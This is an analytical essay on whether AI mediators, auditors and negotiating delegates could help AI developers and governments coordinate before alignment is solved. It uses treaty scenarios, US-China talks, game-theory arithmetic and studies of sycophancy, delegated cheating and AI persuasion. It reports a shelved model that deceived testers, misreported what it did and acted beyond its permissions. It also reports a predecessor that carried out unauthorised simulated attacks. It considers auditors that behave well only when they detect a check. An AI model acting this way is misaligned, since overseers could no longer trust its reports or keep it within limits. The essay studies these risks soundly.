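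Researchers first use these guarded systems to develop AI they can trust to do honest alignment research. They then run enough copies of it to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work. At best, they replace today's AI with a more mathematical design that they can prove is aligned, or at least willing to accept correction. Meanwhile, people debate what the AI should be aligned to, including how far it should obey governments. Around 2040, governments give fully aligned systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to set policy. Alexander says people should then give the systems until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, if the systems want that long.

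This plan combines a slower pace with shared research, far more safety work and a joint decision about each step. Coordination tools play a smaller part than one might expect. AI forecasters advise voters, politicians and journalists during the 2030s and help a sluggish political system accept ambitious reforms, but the treaty already exists by then. The coordination-first view most needs an explanation of why the president proposes the treaty. The story doesn't use an AI mediator or forecaster to explain this, because it assumes that America makes good decisions.

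### What the critics say

Friedman objects to the same assumption. He argues that a scenario can't test a policy while assuming the political change the policy depends on. He also notes that the individual planners give Plan A only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China the way the planners do. He thought a government that feared the AI companies would be more likely to take them over.

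*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan explains in detail how each country could see what the other's chips were doing, but barely explains how the two would decide what to allow. This would be a problem even if both presidents were wise. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a more favourable account, says that open research is the main mechanism for deciding on the rules, since each side would see all of the other's work. But two governments can read the same test results and still disagree about whether to raise the ceiling on what is allowed. An AI mediator might be useful because such disagreements would recur and each decision would involve a lot of technical evidence.

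China might also sign without meaning to comply. A commenter on AI Futures Project's site argued that China would gain by signing and running a secret project, because the treaty would slow America whether or not the project succeeded. The commenter suggested a more pragmatic reading of Plan A, in which the United States gives up part of its lead to give the world several years for alignment research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. On that reading, the treaty could be worth signing even if it eventually failed, as long as it allowed enough time for the research.

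Other critics think the plan allows too much research. One commenter on AI Futures Project's LessWrong post argued that somebody will probably discover and publish a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control over data centres useless. He wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter noted that if American and Chinese researchers worked in each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would learn of an efficient method and could use it in secret. Sharing research can help with alignment, but it can also shorten the delay that makes alignment possible.

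The same discussion covered *Plan S*, a longer halt that the scenario includes as an alternative. Kokotajlo said it might be better than Plan A. Its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years, and one of them would use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo replied that enhanced people might just race faster. His reply also applies to coordination tools, since making people more capable doesn't necessarily make them more cautious.

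The treaty would have to cover more than AI models. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes its limits on robots as the hardest part to negotiate. The scenario caps American robots at 80 million in 2032, and there is no obvious fair number for each country. The caps exist because fast growth could start another arms race. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150 per cent a year and China by 100 per cent, America would be nine times larger than China after ten years. *Gradual Paths* presents inequality as less of a problem. If Alice starts with twice Bob's wealth and both double their wealth every year, Bob is always only a year behind. This is reassuring only if they grow at the same rate and Alice can't use her advantage to attack him.

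Even a treaty that held might not produce an aligned superintelligence. One of the planners at AI Futures Project, replying to a critic on the Alignment Forum, agreed that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophy and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. His main answer was that many people would have years to work with human-level systems, and he hoped they would make progress. More time makes success more likely, but nobody knows how long solving the problem would take.

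### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The real US and Chinese governments began talking in 2026, though about much less. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

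Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

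Bessent said the reasons for talking were shared risks and the danger of a misunderstanding. Those reasons were enough for an alert channel but not for a slowdown. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. During the Shenzhen meetings he went further and opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Three days before Trump met Xi, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough.

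These events match only half of Plan A. China, which is behind, is willing to coordinate, as in the scenario. But in the scenario the American president proposes the treaty, and Trump has shown no wish to give up his country's lead. The exchange of testing methods is a small version of sharing findings, and the alert channel could help both sides respond to an accident. Neither slows development or gives either country a say in what the other builds.

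The news accounts describe leaders and officials negotiating and mention no AI mediator or auditor, so the talks provide little evidence of how well such tools would work. They do suggest where the tools would struggle. Trump's stated objection was that America might lose its lead, and a mediator that found terms faster wouldn't have addressed that concern. Confidential monitoring might have helped a little by making it less risky for the country in the lead to stop.

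### When interests truly conflict

Coordination works best when people want roughly the same thing. Douglas admits that some differences in values are "irreconcilable". His main example is people who would risk misaligned AI to get new medicine in time.

Someone who favours building superintelligence hastily may understand the danger well. Let r be the risk that a hasty superintelligence kills everyone, c the risk from a careful one, and d the person's chance of dying during the delay that care requires. Someone who cares only about living to receive the medicine superintelligence would bring prefers haste when 1 − r > (1 − d)(1 − c). Suppose c is 5 per cent. A 75-year-old with a 30 per cent chance of dying during the delay would accept a value of r up to 33.5 per cent, while a 20-year-old with a 1 per cent chance would accept only about 6 per cent. Better information could correct their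 estimates of r, but if the correct value lay between those two limits, they would still disagree about whether to hurry.

Compensation can narrow the gap, and Alexander argues that powerful AI would create enough surplus for a careful plan to satisfy almost everyone. In Plan A, expert-level systems cure cancer by 2035, well before superintelligence. If treatments like that cut the 75-year-old's chance of dying during the delay to 10 per cent, the risk he would accept falls to 14.5 per cent. The plan also pays every American a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year. Some people have suggested paying the old extra for waiting, or freezing those who die in the hope of reviving them. But money is poor compensation for someone whose mother is dying now, and few people would consider freezing her a cure.

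National hatred creates a different conflict, because some people would most like their own country to win but would rather see everyone die than see the enemy win. Suppose such a person values victory at 10, annihilation at 1 and defeat at 0, and thinks a race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in victory, 40 per cent in defeat and 20 per cent in annihilation. Racing is then worth 4.2 to him. If evidence doubled the risk of annihilation and left the rest evenly split, racing would still be worth 3.4, because annihilation would replace some defeats as well as some victories. Warnings therefore do little to deter him, but he would accept a secure tie that he valued at 5. Such a deal has to guarantee that the enemy won't win, so it depends more on verification than on persuasion.

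Other conflicts are easier to settle than they look. A few people want to fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, which would leave no room for anyone else's plans. But the universe is so large that they could agree to take only a distant part of it. The AI Futures Project has considered how to auction galaxies, but left this out of the main scenario because it worried about putting off policymakers.

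Bargaining is less suitable for people who profit from putting others at risk. If a company could demand payment for every dangerous model it didn't train, it would have a reason to plan more of them. Societies usually forbid such conduct, as with drunk driving, rather than paying people to stop. A law doesn't need the consent of the company, or of the 75-year-old who would accept a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, but it does need a majority willing to pass it and a government able to enforce it on people who know what they are losing.

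## Whether coordination tools need aligned AI first

An AI mediator for the two companies would hold both companies' secrets, and an AI auditor would decide whether either of them had cheated. Defenders of the alignment-first view think this makes the coordination-first plan circular. They can put the objection as an argument:

1. The agreements that would make advanced AI safer require rivals to trust an AI system with something important.
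2. It is unsafe to trust an AI system with something important unless the system is aligned.
3. Nobody yet knows how to align a system that well.

So rivals can't safely use AI to reach those agreements until somebody solves alignment. If all three premises are true, the philanthropist shouldn't pay for the mediator, however badly the companies need one.

### Testing the premises

Many useful agreements don't depend on AI. The American and Soviet governments limited their missiles with the help of satellites and inspectors, and an AI treaty signed this year would need little AI either. AI would help most where a company has to show a rival something secret, such as the code it runs. The objection therefore applies to some of the most valuable coordination tools, but not to coordination in general.

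People can also rely on an agent without trusting its motives. A shop owner can employ a cashier she hardly knows because the till records every sale. Suppose an AI tool is worth G to the parties when it serves them faithfully and costs them L when it betrays them. It betrays them with probability q, and their checks catch a share c of betrayals before any harm occurs. On average they gain from using it if (1 − q)G > q(1 − c)L, or q < G/(G + (1 − c)L). The highest risk of betrayal they could accept is then:

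| Possible loss | No checks | Checks catch 90% | Checks catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 999 times the gain | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

A negotiation over the office thermostat belongs in the top row, and a treaty on superintelligence in the bottom row or below it. Good checks make up for a lot of missing alignment, but the formula holds only if the checks work equally well whatever the tool does. A capable misaligned system might behave well whenever it detected a check and betray the parties only when it didn't, and c would then be close to zero. The second premise is therefore weak for simple tools and stronger for more capable ones.

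The third premise treats alignment as all or nothing. Forethought concedes that nobody can yet build the high-stakes tools it describes, but also writes that "practical alignment seems good enough for many purposes today". Whether it is good enough for a given purpose depends on who could notice if the tool went wrong.

### From summaries to verdicts

Among coordination tools, a summariser needs the least alignment, and present systems can do the work. If an AI system interviews forty safety researchers and circulates a summary, each of them can see whether it left out her point. The summary could still exaggerate how many people hold some view, because the researchers can't see what their colleagues said in private, but asking a few colleagues would probably expose that.

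Tools that only point people to possible problems need slightly more. In a design Forethought calls *structured transparency*, an AI system compares an institution's internal records with its public claims and flags mismatches for human reviewers. A false flag wastes reviewers' time. A missed problem leaves the public no worse off than before, unless people start treating the absence of flags as proof of good conduct. Developers can test such a tool on old cases whose records are now public, such as the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

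A delegate needs much more alignment, because it knows its principal's private limits. Suppose the leading company tells its delegate that it would accept a four-month wait. If the delegate revealed this, the rival would hold out for four months, and the company would receive an ordinary-looking proposal without knowing that three months had been possible. A mediator that knows both sides' limits could harm either side in the same way.

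The company can rehearse the talks against a mock rival and read the whole record. It can also withhold the limit from the delegate, authorise it to offer three months, and require it to ask before offering more. With these precautions, current AI systems could negotiate minor contracts and help human negotiators prepare for major ones.

An AI auditor whose verdict nobody can check is the coordination tool that most needs to be aligned. The rival wants an auditor because it can't see the audited company's files, so it can't compare the verdict with the evidence. The companies could first test the auditor on invented records with planted violations. This would expose an incompetent auditor, but not one that could tell the test from a real audit. The rival might also lose everything if the auditor wrongly cleared a company that was cheating. The objection that coordination tools need aligned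 AI first is therefore nearly right for this tool, and present systems should only help human inspectors decide what to read.

### Flattery and dishonesty

Delegates have to give their principals unwelcome news, which current models tend to avoid. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the Reddit community judged that they had. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

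Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid model. After eight exchanges, those who used the flattering model were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. People also trusted the flattering models more. In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and most companies would like to think of their delegate as objective.

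A small amount of flattery could prevent a deal. Suppose the leading company would accept a wait of up to five months and its rival needs at least three, so any wait between three and five months would suit both. If each delegate encourages its principal to toughen its limit by a little over a month, the leading company will accept less than four months and the rival will demand more than four, leaving no wait that both would accept.

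The study is weaker evidence about mediators, because a mediator has to write terms for both sides and can't endorse two contradictory demands in the same document, although it could still flatter each side in private. The findings also may not apply as well to companies, since Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do about personal quarrels, and companies have lawyers and directors to challenge an adviser. A company could test its delegate for flattery by describing the dispute with the names reversed and seeing whether the advice changed. A commenter under *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* argued that the coordination-first strategy makes reducing flattery a priority for technical researchers. Reducing flattery is alignment work, so on this point the alignment-first view is right that coordination tools need some alignment work.

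A delegate that serves its principal faithfully can still harm other people. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people reported ten die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to write exact rules for a machine to follow. Only about 15 per cent stayed honest when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" and leave the rest to the machine, which let them profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

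Köbis and colleagues also let people write instructions in ordinary language. People did not request cheating significantly more often from machines than from human agents. But many human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Three of the four language models carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, carried out 79 per cent.

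These models mostly did what their principals intended, so they were aligned by the definition used here. Making a delegate more faithful to its principal would not protect the other side from such lies. The other side needs delegates that refuse to deceive it, and someone has to require both companies to use them. Köbis and colleagues found that the most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the principal's own instructions. The ban reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. A negotiation service could add a similar ban to every delegate's instructions, but negotiators would first have to agree on where bluffing ends and lying begins. The stakes in the study were a few cents and the models are now old, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to a treaty or to current systems.

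### Persuasion

Human approval is an obvious protection against a biased mediator, but the mediator might talk people into approving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, measured how persuasive current models are. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities had people discuss a political question by text with a human or an AI, and compared their opinions before and after.

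Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. They had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

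The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to roughly human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people largely could not tell them apart.

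A mediator that interviews each party alone could use the same advantage to push a company towards terms that favoured its rival. The experiments show only that a mediator biased by its training or its operator could be hard to resist. They don't show that it would push anyone in this way, because Hackenburg and colleagues had told the models to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the subject well, which is mildly reassuring about professional negotiators. The companies could limit the length of the mediator's messages and have a separate system check its claims.

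Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The two companies would have finished their wait by then, so the effect may fade too late to help them. A pause before signing might let some of the mediator's influence wear off, but this follow-up came too long afterward to show how quickly that happens.

### The model OpenAI shelved

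In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permission and letting it push through obstacles. (A different model caused the incident that led OpenAI to pause training that month, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes.)

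The UK AI Security Institute had found related behaviour in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, that model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of test runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that it lacked permission for an action but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have recognised that it was in a simulation.

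A negotiating delegate must keep to its instructions and report truthfully on the talks, the two things GPT-6.1 Astra did badly. If a company tells such a model to secure an agreement and the talks stall at three months, the model may treat a fourth month as another obstacle to overcome. The case also suggests that more capable models won't automatically be better delegates, since the newer model did worse on these measures.

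None of this involved a negotiation. OpenAI also discovered the problem before release, so testing can screen out some bad delegates. Ordinary software can also enforce some limits. A negotiation service could reject any offer above three months and compile the record of the talks from its own logs instead of asking the model what had happened. An auditor is harder to constrain this way, because no fixed rule can replace its judgement about whether a company has cheated.

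### Letting aligned AI do the coordinating

Suppose alignment researchers succeed, and each company has an AI system that reliably tries to do what the company intends and negotiates better than any human. Each system would see that a race leaves its company with a payoff of 1 when both companies could have had 3. It would look for an enforceable deal, help design the monitoring, and explain to its own side why a short delay was worthwhile. These systems could probably also invent any cooperation scheme that researchers might invent today.

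Rivals would need to know that the systems were aligned, and with whom. A commenter under Douglas's post, who was otherwise hopeful about aligned AI as a coordinator, thought it might be hard to build systems that "are legibly not trying to subtly help their developers". Even if a company's mediator were honest, the company could fail to convince anybody else to use it.

Two AI safety researchers, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, argued in 2021 about whether aligning each AI system with its principal, the person or organization it acts for, would be enough. Critch had described a future in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems that keep them competitive, until humans lose control of the economy and even shareholders stop receiving profits. Christiano replied that aligning each system well with its principal would basically prevent this, because the people in the story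 accept badly aligned systems for their greater capability. If researchers could align systems with less loss of capability, fewer people would have to choose between capability and alignment.

Critch thought companies would stop improving alignment too soon. In his view, a company deploys a system once it is reliable enough to protect the company's competitive advantage. That standard can be far below what humanity needs to keep control, and competition can then reduce human control step by step. He concluded that better cooperation, through talks with governments or new technology, could raise the standard.

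Christiano and Critch disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano had read Critch as treating cooperation itself as the problem, but Critch replied that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it meant "being both good at cooperation and good at alignment". Christiano agreed that work on AI and cooperation could be worthwhile, even for people whose main concern is human extinction. But he saw it as one of several ways to make people better at handling problems, all of which could also bring new problems sooner. He guessed that improving cooperation had a better balance of benefits and harms than giving people bigger brains, and a worse one than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch accepted this ranking but cautioned that some accurate beliefs might make people less willing to cooperate.

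They also disagreed about which research to fund. Christiano expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to resemble coordination among people, so he favored work on existing human institutions over work on training groups of AI agents. Critch thought Christiano might be underestimating technical work that helps people cooperate. He gave the example of blockchains, which let people make *smart contracts*, agreements that a computer program carries out automatically.

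The two men never settled how alignment affects when companies deploy a system, partly because much of the evidence was confidential. The answer depends on whether safety puts a company at a disadvantage. If aligned systems become as cheap and capable as the alternatives, companies will use them without an agreement, as Christiano hoped. If a company can always make its system safer by giving up some of its lead, an AI aligned with that company may advise against doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, a faithful adviser would point out that racing has a payoff of 4 when the rival is careful. It could recommend a binding contract instead, but only if someone could enforce one. The adviser also serves the company rather than the public, which bears most of the danger.

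### Aligned systems can still fight

Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that AI systems could fail to reach agreements even if each were aligned and extremely intelligent. He compares them to the American and Soviet governments in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to it. Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding it.

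One reason is that several agreements can be better than none while each side prefers a different one. Suppose two AI delegates consider two plans for a pause. Plan X produces the largest total benefit, and plan Y divides the benefit equally:

| | Rival's delegate insists on X | Rival's delegate insists on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's delegate insists on X | Leader gets 5, rival gets 2 | Both get 0 |
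| Leader's delegate insists on Y | Both get 0 | Both get 3 |

If one delegate commits first and the other knows it, the other does best to go along. But if they choose at the same time, they may choose different plans. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the leader's delegate chooses X with probability 3/5 and the rival's delegate chooses X with probability 3/8, which leaves each indifferent between the plans. They then fail to agree 52.5 per cent of the time. On average the leader gets 1.9 and the rival gets 1.2, so both do worse than they would under the plan they like less, and making the delegates more intelligent doesn't change these numbers.

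The delegates could agree to toss a coin, which would give the leader 4 on average and the rival 2.5. But the leader's delegate might prefer a rule that always maximises the total, while the rival's delegate might prefer one that always divides equally. To choose a rule, they would have to solve another bargaining problem of the same kind. Torges concludes that these incompatibility problems recur at every level.

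Different expectations can also cause conflict. One system may make a threat it considers credible while the other treats it as a bluff. The expectations of systems built with machine learning could depend on accidents of training. Torges compares this to human upbringing and cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually about 42 to 48 per cent among Western students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small societies. Two AI systems from separate companies might likewise have learned different ideas of a fair offer.

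Torges therefore thinks the developers should coordinate before they hand the bargaining to their systems. People today can't easily predict which bargaining rule would favour their side, so they have less reason to fight over it. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways and test them against each other, or build one system together. Neither side would have much reason to abandon compatible training, because neither gains when the systems clash.

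This argument shows that alignment doesn't guarantee peace, but not that conflict is likely. People usually manage to settle on a procedure, and Torges allows that reasonable AI systems might too, although training might not make them reasonable. His argument also applies to the coordination-first view. If each company had its own powerful delegate, the delegates could clash in the way he describes. A shared mediator avoids part of this problem because a single system searches for terms.

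### Starting before alignment is solved

Defenders of the coordination-first view can answer the circularity objection by proposing to start where mistakes do little harm. Besides office decisions, Forethought suggests arbitration in purely digital settings, where an AI arbitrator doesn't have to work out what happened in the physical world. A series of small disputes would show how often the system was wrong. But a good record in small disputes is weaker evidence about large ones, because a misaligned system has more to gain from cheating when the stakes are high. The parties would need to test the system again each time they raised the stakes.

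They could also use several auditors built by different developers and investigate if any of them reported a violation. Suppose each of three auditors misses 10 per cent of violations. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same violation only 0.1 per cent of the time. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a flaw that all three share, all three miss the same violation about 5 per cent of the time. Shared flaws are plausible, since Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from several companies. More auditors also mean more false accusations. If each wrongly accuses a careful company 5 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent auditors will do so 14 per cent of the time.

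Keeping a person in charge of the final decision helps most when that person can check what matters. A chief executive can reject a four-month wait that would ruin her company because she can read its terms, but she can't tell whether an auditor has read her rival's files honestly. The persuasion experiments suggest that she should also take advice from someone who hasn't been talking to the mediator.

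Some coordination tools may need no language model at all. The commenter who raised this under Douglas's post called Community Notes, on the social network X, probably the most successful recent tool for helping people think together. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them. The system favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it predicts a user's rating of a note as

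rating = m + u + n + v × w,

where m is the average rating, u is how generous the user is, and n is how helpful the note is once the other terms have done their work. The numbers v and w place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the system infers from past ratings. If a note is popular only with one camp, v × w explains its popularity and n stays low. The system publishes a note when n is high enough.

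Suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to another. A partisan note pleases 90 per cent of the large camp and 10 per cent of the small one, while a fairer note pleases 70 per cent of each. The partisan note wins a simple vote by 82 per cent to 70, but the fairer note wins by 70 per cent to 50 if the system gives both camps equal weight.

Anyone with the ratings can rerun such a formula, so nobody has to take its results on trust. People can still cheat by pretending to belong to the other camp, and a note that both camps like may be false. The method also needs many raters and statements they can all read. It could help the public decide which claims about AI risk to take seriously, but it wouldn't give access to the two companies' secret test results or show either company whether the other was still waiting.

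## Whether the tools would arrive in time, and who would have them first

A tool helps only if people can build and adopt it before the danger it addresses arrives. An AI auditor would be no use to the two companies if engineers finished it a month after one of them had trained the larger model, or if they finished it early but the companies' lawyers then took two years to approve it.

Nobody knows these numbers for any of the tools, but people can try to change them. Increasing D usually takes an agreement, which is what the tools are supposed to produce. Anyone can start reducing T and A without waiting for rivals to agree.

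### Changing the order of inventions

*Differential acceleration* means speeding up technologies that reduce risk so that they arrive before the dangers they address. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for using AI to do this in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want to speed up tools for negotiation and treaty verification, but also forecasting, screening for dangerous viruses, and AI that does alignment research. A defender of the alignment-first view could therefore accept their argument and still spend all the money on alignment.

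They describe several ways to make a tool arrive sooner. To get a better AI mediator, the philanthropist could pay for a collection of past negotiations to train it on and a test that scores the deals it finds. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so the test might attract far more work than she could pay for. She could also fund *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools or divides a long job into steps. Or she could persuade an AI company to reserve some of its chips for the mediator. Access to chips will matter more as AI does more of the research. Other obstacles, such as a clumsy interface or a supplier nobody trusts, have little to do with AI.

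Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect to speed up any important tool by decades. For tools that investors already like, they might gain a few weeks or months. They think even this could matter if it means a remedy arrives before the danger instead of after it. Suppose a company will be able to hide a training run from inspectors in June, and an auditing tool that could find it is due in August. A three-month speed-up would have the tool ready in May. If the tool is due the following March, the same speed-up only shortens the dangerous period from nine months to six.

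The two dates will usually be further apart. If the auditor is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the danger to two years after it, a three-month speed-up changes which comes first in about 6 per cent of cases (3 months out of 48). The speed-up could still be worth funding when the danger is a catastrophe, but the philanthropist would be paying for a small chance of a large benefit.

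The speed-up could also disappear. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that investors may stop funding a tool once a charity pays for it, and that better models may make the charity's work obsolete, as deep learning did with older translation software. Forethought suggests choosing tools that investors neglect and collecting data that many future models could use. Even a temporary speed-up can be enough if it comes at a critical time.

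Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think around 30 per cent of people who work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should focus on such tools now. They could imagine more than half doing so by the time the tools are important. Both figures are judgements. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is more cautious. The organisation would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people in the area, and warns that some projects will achieve very little and some may do harm. Its article draws extensively on Forethought's, so the two are not independent sources where they agree.

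### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. A three-month lead then multiplies that length by 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. A team that adopted each new model immediately could give its AI mediator a 17-hour task when a team three months behind could give its own only a 10-hour task.

The real doubling time is uncertain. The research organisation METR estimates these task lengths, mainly for programming. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that GPT-5 could finish three-hour tasks in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 could finish 12-hour tasks in February 2026. If the length quadrupled in those six months, a three-month lead doubled it. But METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even if the GPT-5 figure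 is exact, a three-month lead could have multiplied task length by anything from 1.3 to 4.7.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' real work than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

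This difference could be a particular problem for coordination tools. Negotiation is messy and has no correct answers to check against, so AI mediators may improve at the slower pace Naam describes, while dangerous abilities that depend on programming may improve at the faster one.

### Money, staff and slow users

80,000 Hours says only a handful of projects are building such tools. In a call for proposals that closed in early 2026, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving planned to award about $8–10 million for AI that helps with forecasting and sound reasoning. At $200,000 per person per year, that money would pay 40 to 50 people for one year. Employing 300 people, in line with the number 80,000 Hours has in mind, would cost $60 million a year.

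Other funding is smaller or has a different purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* is for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. That research overlaps with work on coordination tools, but the call doesn't fund an AI mediator. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) set aside roughly $200,000 for a 2026 competition on reasoning with AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, the 30 fellows in FLF's 12-week program in 2025 produced more than 25 projects. That is roughly three months of one person's work per project, which is enough for a prototype but hardly enough to get a government to use one.

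Businesses have an obvious reason to adopt tools that save them money. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. Forethought expects governments to move more slowly because commercial incentives affect them less, and expects diplomats to lag behind businesses too, but it gives no figures for either. Some uses would also need new laws, for instance to give an oversight body continuous access to an agency's records.

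Serving a large public is also expensive. If an AI mediator can interview someone for a dollar, consulting forty safety researchers would cost $40, but consulting ten million citizens on a single decision would cost $10 million, as much as Coefficient Giving planned to spend on its whole call.

A crisis can make people adopt a technology much faster. 80,000 Hours uses the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 to show how long useful technology can go unused, since researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. Once the pandemic had begun, though, developers and regulators needed less than a year. A frightening AI incident might likewise lead a government that had refused to consider an AI auditor to adopt one quickly, if the incident left it enough time.

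### How fast is too fast

Raymond Douglas accepted the timing condition when a reader raised it in a comment on *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. He said the strategy "definitely" fails if AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. But he thought it might work if AI kept advancing at its 2025 pace and people were quick enough at everything else.

Douglas's main reason was that people make little use of the models they already have. A tool that everybody needs might require nothing better than Claude 4, a model from 2025. The tools that need much stronger AI, such as those for international coordination and overseeing AI laboratories, have few users. He also hoped for a tipping point, after which society would reason well enough to see that it should invest in reasoning even better.

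This makes T less of a problem, but having few users doesn't guarantee a small A. An auditor for an AI treaty might have only a few dozen users, but they would include security services and foreign ministries, which are among the slowest institutions to trust new tools. A mediator for the heads of two companies would be easier to introduce, because the two of them could decide to try it.

Faster AI progress makes adoption the bottleneck. Suppose that at today's pace an auditor will take 12 months to build and another 12 to adopt, and the danger is 36 months away. If AI progress becomes k times faster, both the auditor and the danger arrive k times sooner, but lawyers and legislators work no faster than before. The condition becomes T/k + A < D/k, or k < (D − T)/A. The plan then fails at these speeds:

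| Months to build | Months to adopt | Too late once progress is this many times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 9 | 12 | 2.25 |
| 12 | 9 | 2.67 |
| 12 | 12, starting today | 3 |
| 12 | 24 | 1 |

Saving three months on adoption helps more than saving three on building, because faster AI shortens the building anyway. Starting adoption before the tool is ready, for example by drafting the contracts and trying out weaker versions, helps even more. At today's pace, it is already too late if institutions need 24 months to adopt a tool after it works.

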